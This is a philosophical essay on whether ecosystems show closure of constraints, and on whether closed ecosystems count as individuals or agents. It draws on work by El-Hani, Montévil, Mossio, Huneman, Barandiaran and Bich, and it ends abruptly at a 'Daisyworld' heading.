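An ecologist who has found a module still has to show that its members are constraints and that they maintain one another. One proposal is to treat ecosystems as autocatalytic sets, a term from Kauffman's work on the origin of life for collections of molecules that speed up one another's production. In a meadow, clover and bees would be each other's "catalysts" because clover feeds bees and bees pollinate clover.

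Autocatalytic sets suit ecosystems because they are closed in a basic way but depend more on outside conditions than organisms do. They also turn the search for closure into the definite task of finding a group in which each member is produced with help from another. But the result depends on the accuracy of the list of who helps whom. Listing bees as helpers of clover, for example, assumes that clover depends on bees, which field experiments have to establish.

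El-Hani and Nunes-Neto are also exploring whether equations for populations that affect each other can represent closure. The classic predator–prey equations show why this needs care. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply when left alone, a is the rate at which each predator catches them, b converts prey eaten into new predators, and m is the rate at which predators die. Each population changes the other's growth. But if we set P to zero, the prey multiply faster, and if we set N to zero, the predators die out. Only the predators depend on the other population, so these equations describe a coupled system that is not closed. Real predators can also support their prey, for example by keeping nutrients in a bromeliad pool, but the equations would need more terms to represent this.

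In a more ambitious attempt, the biologist Steven Peck and the social scientist Andrew Heiss combined closure with Vellend's four processes in their 2021 paper *Can constraint closure provide a generalized understanding of community dynamics in ecosystems?* They propose that selection, drift, dispersal and speciation act as constraints on a "flow of species" through a community, much as enzymes act on a flow of matter. For instance, dispersal affects which species arrive, and selection affects which of them stay.

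Peck and Heiss built a computer model of ecosystem closure. Each "agent" is a simulated species, defined by its traits and the role those traits give it. The agents occupy cells that represent niches, or ways of making a living, rather than places on a map. Each cell has a score that determines which species can live there. Peck and Heiss predicted that if the four processes acted as closed loops of constraints, standard measures of the community would settle into stable patterns. They report such patterns in the number of species, how evenly the species were represented, how fast they replaced each other, and their fitness. They argue from this that closure could in principle explain the stability of ecosystems, but they do not claim that the model represents any particular ecosystem.

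The stable patterns are weak evidence of closure because many systems, such as a marble in a bowl, settle down without being closed. Evidence that the four processes form a closed set would have to show that each is maintained by another, for example that dispersal helps maintain selection and depends in turn on one of the others. Calling drift a constraint is also odd, since drift is a pattern of random change and not a lasting structure. Peck and Heiss acknowledge that extending the idea this far calls for caution. El-Hani and Nunes-Neto, who would benefit from the result, also think that nobody has yet shown convincingly that Vellend's processes are constraints.

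### When a species helps its rivals

A shrub that improves the soil for all its neighbours does little to maintain itself in particular. Dussault argues that such cases undermine the theory's explanation of why species are present, and the problem would remain even if ecologists found mutual dependence everywhere.

His argument uses three ways ecologists group species. A guild contains species that use the same resource similarly. A functional response group contains species that react similarly to changes in their environment. A functional effect group contains species that contribute similarly to an ecosystem process, such as the spread of seeds. A species can live in a place if it tolerates the conditions, which depends on its response group, and can compete for the resources, which depends on its guild. Its function in the ecosystem depends on its effect group.

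Guilds and effect groups often differ. Some birds spread seeds by swallowing fruit, some by storing seeds and forgetting them, and others by accidentally carrying seeds in their feathers. All of them belong to the same effect group, but the birds that carry seeds in their feathers don't use the seeds as food and so belong to a different guild. Dung beetles belong to the same guild because they all feed on dung, but some live inside it, some bury pieces underneath it and some roll balls of it away. These habits lead to different kinds of decomposition, so the beetles belong to different effect groups.

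Suppose the soil-improving shrub needs rich soil to grow. A second shrub arrives that needs the same soil and uses it better, but doesn't enrich it. By enriching the soil, the first shrub now helps its rival displace it, and once the first shrub is gone, nothing enriches the soil. Ecologists call this kind of displacement a negative selection effect. Dussault concludes that a species' role in an ecosystem has only limited relevance to why the species is there, whereas the organizational theory says the role helps explain its presence.

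The defenders require effects to be "precise", so by their standard the shrub has no function, at least when its effect is this general. Treating a functional group as the constraint, instead of a single species, solves less than it seems to, because rich soil helps every plant that can use it, including plants outside the group that enriches it.

The objection is much weaker where a species performs its role just by doing what it needs to survive. Fungi that feed on dead wood break it down in the process, so any newcomer that outcompetes them for dead wood will also have to break it down, and the role will survive the change of species. The role of root bacteria that supply nitrogen is more vulnerable, since a strain might take the plant's sugars and supply little in return. This suggests that closure will be more robust for roles like decomposition than for services that use up resources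 and that a competitor could skip. It also supports Lean's point about openness better than the appeal to equilibrium did, because the more species arrive from outside, the more likely it is that one of them will use what the residents maintain without helping to maintain it.

### Do ecologists need closure?

Even if some ecosystems are closed, closure may have little to do with what ecologists mean by "function". Odenbaugh (2018), in *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, argues that ecosystem ecologists rarely provide evidence of closure, though they do say what decomposers or nitrogen-fixing bacteria contribute to. He therefore favours a version of the causal-role theory. On this view, a starfish that makes room for other species by eating the dominant mussels on a shore has the function of increasing diversity, even if no one has shown that the diversity helps to keep the starfish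 there.

Odenbaugh's claim about evidence is hard to dispute. Even for bromeliads, the experiments give much stronger evidence that the animals contribute to the plant than that the plant and animals form a closed loop. Hardly anyone has looked for closure, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that few ecosystems are closed. But without that evidence, closure can't justify most of the statements ecologists make about functions.

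The objection that causal-role accounts count too many effects as functions also applies to ecosystems. If an invasive species contributes to an ecosystem's capacity to collapse, and an ecologist wants to explain the collapse, then destroying the ecosystem counts as one of the species' functions. Dussault, who rejects the organizational theory, agrees that this is a problem. He points out that ecologists mostly use "function" for contributions to processes that help an ecosystem keep going, such as plant growth and nutrient cycling. Lean sees the flexibility as an advantage. He thinks conservation biologists want to protect many things that don't belong to any self-maintaining system, so an account of causes serves them better than a theory of purposes.

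Dussault and Bouchard proposed an account in 2017 that lies between these two. They define a part's function as its contribution to an ecosystem's propensity to persist, meaning the ecosystem's ability to absorb disturbances and remain the same kind of ecosystem. A coral reef, for example, persists if it is still a reef after a storm. The part doesn't have to owe its existence to the ecosystem. A drought-resistant grass can have a function because it would keep a grassland productive in a dry decade, even if the grassland doesn't help sustain the grass.

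This fits research on biodiversity well. Several species may do the same job but respond differently to heat or disease, so that when one declines another takes over. The benefit comes from this variety, but it is hard to say which constraint the variety is or what maintains it. El-Hani and Nunes-Neto admit that their theory needs more work here, though they see no fundamental obstacle. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, compare their account with a broader version of the selected-effects theory, in which functions can arise because things are retained as well as because they reproduce. They test both accounts on dormant species, non-living items and populations kept up by immigration, which are also difficult cases for closure.

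But a propensity to persist is no easier to observe than closure, and Odenbaugh complains that ecologists rarely provide evidence for either. Persistence also has many causes. A desert might persist because its climate is steady and few species can invade, while the species already there contribute little. The persistence account therefore covers more of what explains how an ecosystem lasts. Closure concerns the narrower question of whether the rest of the ecosystem maintains the parts that help it last.

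### Is closure a modelling choice?

Some philosophers think participants in these disputes expect too much of the concept. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, argues that closure is best understood as a highly general model. Like the frictionless plane in physics, it deliberately omits details that researchers must add before applying it to a real case. For example, they must decide which time scale to study and what to treat as a constraint. On this view, counterexamples to the definition matter less than whether the model leads to good research.

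Rider draws support from medicine, where Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto used closure to model how breast tissue takes shape in a three-dimensional culture of cells and fibres. The cells exert forces on the fibres, and the altered fibres affect the other cells. Experimenters can add or remove constraints to see what each contributes. Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani likewise described their bromeliad as a simplified model of a possible ecosystem. Ecologists do not yet have a model as developed as the tissue model, but the nitrogen experiments with spiders suggest what one would involve.

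Treating closure as a model explains why two ecologists can draw the edge of the same closed system differently without either being mistaken. But if this view were taken so far that closure depended on the researcher's choices, the functions based on closure would depend on them too. That would undermine one of the theory's main attractions, since its defenders object to causal-role accounts of function for making functions depend on what a researcher wants to explain.

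A more modest version avoids this. Researchers choose the boundary, the time scale and how finely to divide the system, but once they have chosen, they can still be wrong about which parts depend on which. For example, nobody's purposes affect whether spider droppings make a bromeliad grow longer leaves, or whether longer leaves support more spiders.

Philosophers often reject a theory of function because it counts too many things as functional, or too few. In *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function*, the philosopher Colby Clark thinks this is a bad test because it assumes that ecosystems have sharp edges. He imagines three species that live together on an island and a fourth that sometimes comes over from a neighbouring island and affects them. Clark argues that it is hard to decide under any major theory whether the fourth species has a function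 in the island's ecosystem, although each theory is useful for understanding the case.

This is a problem for the organizational theory because T's home population may help to sustain A, B and C by sending migrants, while those three species do nothing to sustain the home population. The theory's defenders could deny that the home population has a function, but Clark finds this dubious if the ecosystem partly depends on that population. They could instead treat both islands as one larger system, but then members of T that never leave home would have a function in relation to an island they never visit.

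The first option is less of a problem than Clark suggests. T's home population can be an important external condition without having a function on the island, like the lightning that supplies nitrogen. It would gain a function if the island's species began to help maintain it, and an ecologist could investigate whether they do.

In keeping with his standard of usefulness, Clark recommends defining an ecological community relative to a research question. This is sensible advice for choosing between theories of function. A biologist who wants to know why a shore has so many species can use causal roles, and one who wants to know whether a reef will survive the next storm can use persistence. Neither needs to settle what "function" means. But if the question is whether a forest maintains itself, closure bears directly on the answer. The answer depends heavily on whether the dependences form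 a circle and how much of the forest the circle contains, and for most forests nobody has measured either.

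## Does closure make an ecosystem an individual?

Suppose an ecologist measured the dependences in a forest and found that most formed a closed loop. She would know that the forest largely maintains itself, but might still wonder whether it is an individual in the way a tree or a fox is.

The theory's defenders have given more than one answer. In their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy*, Moreno and Mossio conjecture that "closure in fact defines biological individuality". Taken literally, this makes every closed ecosystem an individual. In the same year, Montévil and Mossio wrote that every organism is closed but that a closed system need not be an organism. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, said only that their account "might possibly concede" that ecosystems could be closed. Nunes-Neto, El-Hani and Lefevre (2018), in *The organizational approach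 of ecological systems*, listed the individuality of ecosystems among the topics they aimed to elaborate. In 2024, El-Hani and Nunes-Neto stressed that ecosystems are less stable and cohesive than organisms and typically lack agency. El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, called ecosystems individuals, though weak ones.

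These answers conflict less than they seem to, because "individual" has several meanings. Someone who says that an ecosystem is closed without being an individual could mean any of three things:

1. It is not an organism.
2. It is not a unit of selection, meaning something that natural selection can favour as a whole over others of its kind.
3. It is not a countable thing with a boundary.

### Organisms and units of selection

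El-Hani and colleagues count a closed ecosystem as a unit, but they reject the idea that ecosystems are superorganisms because the parts of an ecosystem depend on one another less tightly than the parts of a typical organism do. Their position differs from both that of Clements, who saw a community as an organism, and that of Gleason, who saw it as a collection of species.

Natural selection provides a different standard. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls something a Darwinian individual if it belongs to a population whose members vary, pass on their traits when they reproduce, and survive or reproduce better because of some of those traits. A rabbit easily meets this standard. Bromeliad pools vary, and some presumably last longer than others, but a new pool fills with rain and whatever animals and microbes reach it, perhaps from several older pools, so it has no clear parent to inherit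 traits from. Forests also lack a clear parent.

Huneman (2014), in *Individuality as a Theoretical Scheme. II*, accepts that ecosystems are not units of selection. He calls units of selection "strong" individuals and thinks ecology deals only with weak ones. El-Hani and colleagues don't need to settle whether ecosystems are units of selection, because they treat closure as a criterion for physiological individuals, which they distinguish from Darwinian ones. They point out that some organisms are not Darwinian individuals either.

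Ecosystems are not clear cases of physiological individuals, though. El-Hani and colleagues describe physiological individuals as having a metabolism, varied interacting parts, and capacities such as self-repair, growth and reproduction. A forest has varied parts and can regrow after a fire. But its metabolism is arguably just the combined metabolism of its members, and it does not clearly reproduce.

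Moreno and Mossio's conjecture implies that a closed ecosystem is a countable thing with a boundary, but not that it is an organism or a unit of selection. El-Hani and colleagues accept without qualification that closed ecosystems are countable things with boundaries, and Huneman accepts this at least for ecosystems whose members interact strongly enough.

One can accept the claim and keep closure. Chauvier argues in *Individuality and Aggregativity* that life does not necessarily build individuals and that philosophers should take aggregates seriously. A forest could then maintain itself as an aggregate, and there might be no fact about where one forest stops and the next begins.

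### What makes an individual weak

Huneman starts from interactions, developing the social scientist Herbert Simon's idea of quasi-independence. His account uses the best theory of a domain to determine how strongly the things in it interact, then sets a threshold. A group is a weak individual if its members interact above that threshold with one another and below it with everything else, whether or not the group reproduces, undergoes selection or has a skin.

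Different thresholds pick out different groups, and weak individuals can be nested. The microbes in an animal's gut might form one, the animal another, and the community it lives in a third. Different theories can also pick out different individuals, because they are based on different interactions. An immunologist and an ecologist might disagree about where the same animal ends without either being wrong.

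An individual's boundary lies where interactions weaken. The more gradually they weaken, the blurrier the boundary, and it may overlap with a neighbour's. Huneman concludes that we can't assume that organisms have sharp boundaries and ecosystems have fuzzy ones, since some organisms, such as slime moulds, are hard to delimit. He suggests that some tightly integrated ecosystems are more individual than some organisms, though only studying their interactions could establish this.

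Even hostile interactions can help hold a weak individual together. A predator that eats grazing animals helps the plants they would have eaten, and a strong competitor helps the species that compete with its rivals. Huneman expects ecosystem engineering, in which organisms change their physical surroundings, to give the best clue to an ecosystem's boundary. For example, earthworms alter the acidity of the soil, which affects everything that lives in it, sometimes for generations.

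El-Hani and colleagues apply Huneman's term "weak individual" to closed ecosystems, but his criterion differs from closure. Huneman measures how strongly things interact and deliberately leaves functions out of his general scheme, while closure requires things to maintain one another. In the simple predator–prey equations, each population strongly affects the other, but only the predators depend on the prey, so the pair could be a weak individual in Huneman's sense without being closed. Plants and soil fungi might be closed without being a weak individual in his sense, if they maintain each other slowly but interact more strongly, day to day, with passing animals. Evidence that a forest has a cohesive food web therefore supports weak individuality in Huneman's sense but doesn't establish that the forest is closed.

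Weak individuality may also be a step towards the strong kind. Huneman thinks selection can act on something as a whole only if it already holds together, and that selection can then stabilize the interactions that hold it together. An ecosystem that is not a unit of selection today could in principle become one.

### Counting closed systems

If closure defines individuals, it should determine how many there are. Its two basic conditions, that each member of a set depends on another member and enables another member, don't determine this number. The derivation below builds on Montévil and Mossio's definition but is not taken from the published theory.

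Write X → Y when constraint X directly enables constraint Y. Suppose one pond contains the constraints A and B, a pond on another continent contains C and D, and the only dependences are these:

A → B, B → A, C → D, D → C

Each of the four constraints (A, B, C and D) depends on another of the four and enables another. The set therefore meets both conditions, even though nothing connects the two ponds.

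Montévil and Mossio add a rule that a closed set must not divide into two closed sets. This rule excludes the pair of ponds, but it gives the wrong answer in two other cases.

In one of them, the two halves support each other. Adding B → C and D → A makes the four constraints form a ring, A → B → C → D → A, as well as two small loops. The set fails the test because it still divides into {A, B} and {C, D}, which each meet both conditions, even though it would be natural to count it as one system. This matters because organisms contain many overlapping loops. Montévil and Mossio could reply that neither half is closed once it belongs to a larger closed set, as they say of the heart and lungs. But then one has to know that the whole is a single closed system before deciding whether its halves are closed, and the test was supposed to help settle whether the whole is a single system.

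In the other case, a one-way bridge joins the two loops. B → C and D → A are removed, and a fifth constraint M is added, with B → M and M → C. M might be a log jam in a river, supplied with logs by an upstream wood and protecting a downstream marsh from floods. All five constraints meet both conditions. The set cannot divide into two closed sets, because M has to stay with both B and C, B has to stay with A, and C has to stay with D. The wood, the jam and the marsh therefore count as one system, even though the wood would carry on unchanged if the marsh disappeared.

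A different requirement handles all three cases. Every member of the set must be reachable from every other member by following the arrows. The unconnected ponds fail because no path leads from A to C. The ring passes. The river fails because no path leads from the marsh back to the wood. Any set of two or more constraints that meets this requirement also meets the two basic conditions, since each member must have an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member.

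The largest sets of this kind cannot overlap. If two of them shared a member, paths through that member would connect everything in one set to everything in the other and back, so the two would be a single set. Each constraint therefore belongs to at most one closed system, and the systems can be counted. The river contains two closed systems, and the log jam belongs to neither.

### When the largest set absorbs the organism

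Looking for the largest set keeps an animal's heart and lungs from counting as an individual of their own, but it creates a new difficulty when organisms maintain each other, as a bromeliad and the inhabitants of its pool may. If these dependences are direct enough, there is a path from the plant's tissues to the pool and back. The largest set then contains both the plant and the pool, so the plant alone doesn't count as closed, just as a heart doesn't. Montévil and Mossio recognize that organisms depend on one another so often that most of them might not count as closed.

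El-Hani and colleagues describe how this can happen as a researcher widens a model. She may start with one closed system and find constraints that connect it to a second. If she models both together, some of those constraints may turn out to be inside a larger closed system. They see this as a useful freedom, since researchers can set the scale to suit their question. This freedom is harder to accept if closure defines individuality, because a plant should not stop being an individual when somebody starts studying its pool.

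Montévil and Mossio keep organisms separate in several ways. They exclude indirect dependence, as in their example of hunters and cooks, and they use the tendency to closure to identify organisms within a larger closed system. Their most promising proposal for ecosystems concerns levels. A single cell usually contributes too little to constrain the processes of the animal it belongs to. The features that constrain those processes, such as the tubular shape of a blood vessel, exist only where many cells act together. An animal's cells can therefore be closed systems inside a closed animal without merging with it.

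Much the same is true of a bee in a meadow. The clover population helps feed the bee, but one bee has a negligible effect on the clover. Only the bee population constrains the clover's reproduction, so no path runs from this bee's wings back to the clover, and the bee remains a closed system of its own. Montévil and Mossio suggest that ecosystems could be a further level of organization above organisms, which would be consistent with this.

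The proposal fails where one organism makes a large difference, as when a single bromeliad holds its entire pool. This is awkward for the theory because small, tightly connected ecosystems are the best candidates for closure and also the most likely to absorb one of their members. A defender of closure could accept that the plant and pool together are the individual, or say that the plant merely tends to closure within it.

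### Bacteria, sea slugs and borrowed chloroplasts

Partnerships between species are a good test of where one individual ends, because they lie between a single organism and an ecosystem. In *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, Hernández and Vecchi (2019) examine how organisms come to rely on what other organisms produce, and ask whether closure belongs to each partner or to the partnership as a whole.

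One of their examples is *Prochlorococcus marinus*, an abundant marine bacterium. It has lost the genes for an enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide, which can kill a pure culture within hours. It survives in the sea only because other organisms remove the hydrogen peroxide, and those organisms can survive without *Prochlorococcus*. Hernández and Vecchi conclude that the partners are closed separately and do not form a larger individual. The path requirement gives the same result because the dependence runs only one way.

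Hernández and Vecchi's other main example is the green sea slug *Elysia chlorotica*, which feeds on the alga *Vaucheria*. The slug digests most of the alga but keeps its chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, inside cells in its gut. It can then live for several months on photosynthesis alone. This is puzzling because chloroplasts need a steady supply of new proteins to repair themselves, and the slug doesn't keep the alga's nucleus, which normally helps provide them. They report that the chloroplast has the gene for only one of 12 essential photosynthetic enzymes.

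Hernández and Vecchi consider three explanations for how the chloroplasts keep working in the slug. The chloroplasts might make everything they need, leftover algal products might last for months, or the slug might supply the missing proteins. They favour the third, citing evidence that slugs kept without algae for months still produce essential proteins, using genes that their ancestors acquired from the alga. On this account, the slug helps repair the chloroplasts, which feed it. Hernández and Vecchi call this a merging of two systems of constraints, and think it makes sense to attribute closure to the partnership.

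The conclusion depends heavily on the evidence that the slug makes the proteins. If leftover algal products keep the chloroplasts working, the slug is living off a store that slowly runs down. It would still house the chloroplasts, but the case that it repairs them would be much weaker.

The slug does not pass chloroplasts to its offspring, so every generation has to eat the alga again. Even if the partnership is closed, it therefore lacks the inheritance that a Darwinian individual, or unit of selection, needs. Partners that have merged further do reproduce together. The single-celled *Paulinella chromatophora* contains two photosynthetic bodies that cannot reproduce alone and import proteins from their host. Mitochondria, which supply energy in the cells of animals and plants, also get most of their proteins from the rest of the cell. Hernández and Vecchi regard such cases as the extreme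 end of a continuum, where a partnership has become a new kind of organism.

Most ecosystems are probably closer to *Prochlorococcus* on this continuum. Their members affect one another mainly through food, waste and shared surroundings, and seldom build one another's parts. But *Prochlorococcus* depends on its neighbours without helping to maintain them, whereas the members of a closed ecosystem must help maintain, directly or indirectly, the neighbours they depend on. "Weak individual" is a reasonable name for a system whose members maintain one another but can often replace their partners.

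### How open can an individual be?

El-Hani and colleagues define an individual's boundary by function rather than by physical edges. A bacterium is part of an animal if it depends on at least one of the animal's constraints and helps maintain at least one. A bacterium that does only one of these is outside the individual, even if it lives in the gut. The boundary of a closed forest is therefore a list of its members, which may not match any line on the ground.

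They then propose measuring how open an individual is by the ratio of its closed constraints to its connecting constraints, which link it to its surroundings and are either only enabling or only dependent. On their proposal, individuality decreases as openness increases, so cells, organisms and ecosystems could all be individuals to different degrees.

As worded, the ratio falls as a system becomes more open, when it should rise. Montévil and Mossio's diagram has three closed constraints and two connecting ones, which gives 3/2 = 1.5. If the system came to rely on four more outside constraints, the ratio would drop to 3/6 = 0.5. Inverting the ratio fixes this, since it then rises from 2/3 to 2.

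Even the corrected ratio counts all connecting constraints equally, whether or not they help maintain the system. For example, an abandoned web counts as a connecting constraint, so a spider that leaves a hundred old webs behind would count as more open than one that leaves ten, although it relies no more on its surroundings. A better ratio would count only the outside constraints that help maintain the system, and give more weight to those it can't do without. The ratio also depends on how finely the researcher divides the system, as any count of constraints does. El-Hani and colleagues say the idea needs further development, and they give no counts for a real ecosystem.

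### Is it still the same forest?

An individual also has to persist as its parts change. Trees die and species come and go, so a list of members will not identify a forest two centuries later. El-Hani and colleagues suggest that researchers can recognize the same closed system at a later time by checking whether its constraints still depend on one another in the same or a similar enough pattern, whether an equivalent set of roles still maintains it, or both. If one species of leaf-chewing insect replaces another in a bromeliad pool, the pool can remain the same individual by both tests.

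Similarity alone can't establish that a system is the same one over time, because different systems can be alike. The bromeliads that Louca and colleagues studied contained different microbes with similar metabolic roles, but they were separate pools. El-Hani and colleagues also look for overlap, meaning that some of the constraints, dependences or roles carry over from one period to the next.

An ecosystem can change greatly over time even if its species overlap from each decade to the next. A lake, for example, can silt up and become a marsh and then a wood. If the only roles are producer, consumer and decomposer, the roles never change, so the lake and the wood are one individual. If the roles are defined more specifically, the lake stops existing at some point in the process. El-Hani and colleagues accept that what counts as "sufficiently similar" depends on the model a researcher uses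 for a particular kind of system.

They also adopt an idea from a 2020 paper by Montévil and Mossio, who hold that identity depends on history as well as present organization. An organism's identity comes partly from its genealogical connection to its ancestors. It is less clear what kind of history could help give a forest its identity. If its species arrived from different places at different times, as Gleason thought, the forest has many lines of descent and no single ancestor.

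Hernández and Vecchi propose a weaker requirement, that only the circular pattern of mutual dependence has to persist. The components, the arrangement of their interactions and their functions can all change. This could explain how a forest remains closed through a complete turnover of species. But every closed system is circular, so circularity cannot distinguish an old forest that has changed from a new one that has replaced it. Hernández and Vecchi leave open whether closure in this sense is strong enough to support claims about individuality.

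## Why might a closed ecosystem still not be an agent?

Even if a closed forest counts as an individual, it may not be an agent. Its trees grow, its foxes hunt and its fungi digest dead wood, but it is unclear whether the forest itself does anything more. El-Hani and Nunes-Neto say that ecosystems typically lack agency. This claim needs an argument, because closure already gives a forest some of what agents have, including self-maintenance and standards that its parts can fail to meet.

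Much depends on what "agent" means. A well-known AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig applies the word to anything one can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. That covers a thermostat, so calling software an "AI agent" doesn't show that it has agency in any stronger sense. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, objected that most such definitions rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They proposed three conditions, each necessary for agency and together sufficient:

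1. Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its interaction with those surroundings.
3. Normativity: the system regulates the interaction according to norms of its own.

### What the three conditions require

Individuality must not depend on an observer. A desk, a pen and a computer form a workplace only because somebody uses them together. If an agent's identity depended on an observer, we would have to explain what makes the observer an individual, perhaps by appealing to another observer, and so on without end. An organism avoids this regress because it keeps rebuilding itself and its boundary.

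Asymmetry is harder to define. It can't simply mean that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still flying somewhere. Another possible criterion is statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. This may not distinguish a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, because they move in almost the same way after the first split second.

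Barandiaran and colleagues settle on control over the conditions of the interaction. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during a limited time T

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The third adds an asymmetry because the system changes p, which is one or more of the conditions in Q. For example, a diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, and this choice matters for ecosystems.

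The normativity requirement excludes movements such as the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which comes from the person's own body but serves no goal. A norm is a standard that a system can fail to meet, so gravity is not a norm for a planet, which can't fail to obey it. The norm must also come from the system itself, so Barandiaran and colleagues do not accept a machine as a model of agency if it only optimizes a function that somebody else fixed.

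Their examples show how a system can meet some conditions and not others:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
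| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system such as a forest can benefit from an interaction without being the agent in it. For example, warmth keeps a kitten alive, so being warmed meets one of the kitten's norms, but its mother does the warming.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Bacteria such as *E. coli* swim by rotating thin filaments called flagella. The cell runs in a fairly straight line when the flagella turn one way, and tumbles and faces a new direction when they turn the other way. Receptors respond to chemicals in the water, and a protein called CheY links them to the flagella. When CheY picks up a phosphate group, it leaves the receptor and binds to the flagellar motor, which makes the cell tumble. The cell tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising, so on average it drifts up the gradient. It has no information about its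 position and detects only concentrations rising and falling over time.

The bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and machinery, so it is an individual. It changes the conditions under which it encounters sugar by changing how its flagella turn. The sugar feeds the metabolism that rebuilds the receptors, flagella and membrane, so swimming away from sugar is a failure by a standard that comes from the cell's own survival.

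### Applying the conditions to a forest

A closed forest meets the first condition only in part, much as it is at most a weak individual. Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes that depend on and enable one another. This closely resembles closure, and the forest seems to fit it easily. But they add that any of these processes would tend to run down outside the network. This is true of the processes in a liver cell, but a bird can move to another forest and an oak can grow in a park.

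The second condition is more doubtful. In a drought, trees close the pores in their leaves and lose less water to the air. This changes how the forest exchanges water with the atmosphere and helps some of its members survive. It might count as agency under a literal reading of the 2009 definition, which requires only a change that depends on the system and helps maintain some of its processes. But on the same reading, a forest would also act whenever one of its deer ran from a flood.

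Barandiaran and colleagues rule out this reading in a footnote that requires the change to come from the system as a whole. A change doesn't count if it comes from a part following its own fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole. A tree closes its pores when it is short of water, and it would do the same alone in a field. The drought response therefore belongs to the trees, even though they depend on the rest of the forest. Moreno argues that collaboration and symbiosis are compatible with the autonomy of organisms, and that we need the idea of autonomy to understand these relationships.

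As for the third condition, a closed forest arguably has norms. It lasts only while its parts maintain one another, so some changes are good or bad for its survival. But nothing seems to adjust the forest's interactions to meet these norms. Each organism's behaviour serves its own survival and reproduction, and when this harms the whole, as with microbes that turn a bromeliad's nitrate into gas, the harm may go uncorrected. When rain ends a drought, the forest, like the kitten, benefits from something it did not do.

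A defender of forest agency could object that everything an animal does is also produced by its parts. Each muscle cell contracts because of its own chemistry, but we still say that the animal runs. The difference is presumably that the animal's nervous system coordinates the cells according to the state of the whole animal. We need an account of regulation to find out whether a forest has anything comparable.

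### Regulation and stability

Bich, in *Biological Organization*, describes two capacities that go together in organisms: producing and repairing their parts, and changing what they do as conditions change. The bacterium *Synechococcus*, for example, both photosynthesizes and converts nitrogen gas into a usable form. The oxygen from photosynthesis is toxic to the enzyme that converts nitrogen, so the cell photosynthesizes by day and converts nitrogen at night, with an internal clock that activates different genes for each. Closure concerns only the first capacity and doesn't require anything like this clock.

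Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, distinguish two ways of coping with a disturbance. One is dynamic stability, in which the couplings that keep a system running also bring it back to a steady state. Suppose a chain of enzymes makes a product that inhibits the first enzyme. Production slows when the product builds up and speeds up when it runs short. No part of the chain specializes in detecting a surplus. The enzyme that slows down also helps make the product, and its response depends directly on how much product there is.

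Regulation requires an additional part that specializes in handling disturbances. Bich and colleagues call this part R and the basic self-maintaining system C, and list five requirements:

1. C produces R.
2. R's activity does not depend directly on the rate at which C produces it. They call this dynamical decoupling.
3. A specific change inside or outside the system activates R, and this change is not a change in the amount of R.
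4. R switches C from one way of working to another.
5. The new way of working copes with the change that activated R.

The main example is how *E. coli* digests sugar. It uses glucose when it can, but also has genes for enzymes that digest lactose. A protein called the repressor blocks these genes until lactose disables it. A second protein helps turn the genes on, but only when glucose is scarce. The cell therefore makes the enzymes in large amounts only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. The cell contains only about four copies of the repressor, and this number stays fairly constant. The switch depends on whether lactose has changed the repressor's shape, not on the amount of repressor.

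In a network that relies on mutual feedback, the effects of a disturbance have to spread through many local interactions before the system settles, which usually takes longer in a larger network. Such a network also has difficulty producing several distinct responses and reaching the right one. A specialized part can instead detect a particular disturbance and quickly switch the system to a suitable way of working, and the system's size doesn't slow it down in the same way. When this part controls how the system interacts with its surroundings, as in bacterial swimming, Bich and colleagues call the result adaptive agency.

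Most of what steadies a forest looks like dynamic stability. If caterpillars multiply, the birds that eat them may multiply too, until the caterpillars decline. The response is a change in the numbers of birds and caterpillars, which are both part of the food web it steadies. It may work very well, but no separate part of the forest has detected an outbreak and switched the rest to a different way of working.

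A better candidate for regulation is the store of dormant seeds in some fire-prone places. Plants produce these seeds, which contribute little to the community until heat or smoke makes them germinate. Fast-growing plants then cover the burnt ground, and the community works differently for several years. This comes close to meeting all five requirements. But the seeds replace part of the vegetation, whereas CheY changes how the flagella turn without replacing them. The seeds look more like spare parts than a control system, though they show that regulation in an ecosystem is at least conceivable.

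Bich and colleagues say that regulation requires a specialized part. Barandiaran and colleagues seem to disagree, since they say that an agent's control over its interactions must not come from a central controller. Both groups use the swimming bacterium as an example, but Barandiaran and colleagues specify one whose swimming depends on its metabolism, while Bich and colleagues stress that the steering mechanism in the classical model operates independently of metabolism.

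The views are partly compatible, since the regulator that Bich and colleagues describe is built by the system it belongs to and helps maintain that system. But the difference matters for ecosystems, because a forest is much more likely to have a response spread across the whole forest than a specialized regulator. Someone who thinks forests are agents could therefore accept the three conditions but reject the requirement of a specialized part as too closely modelled on cells.

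### Daisyworld

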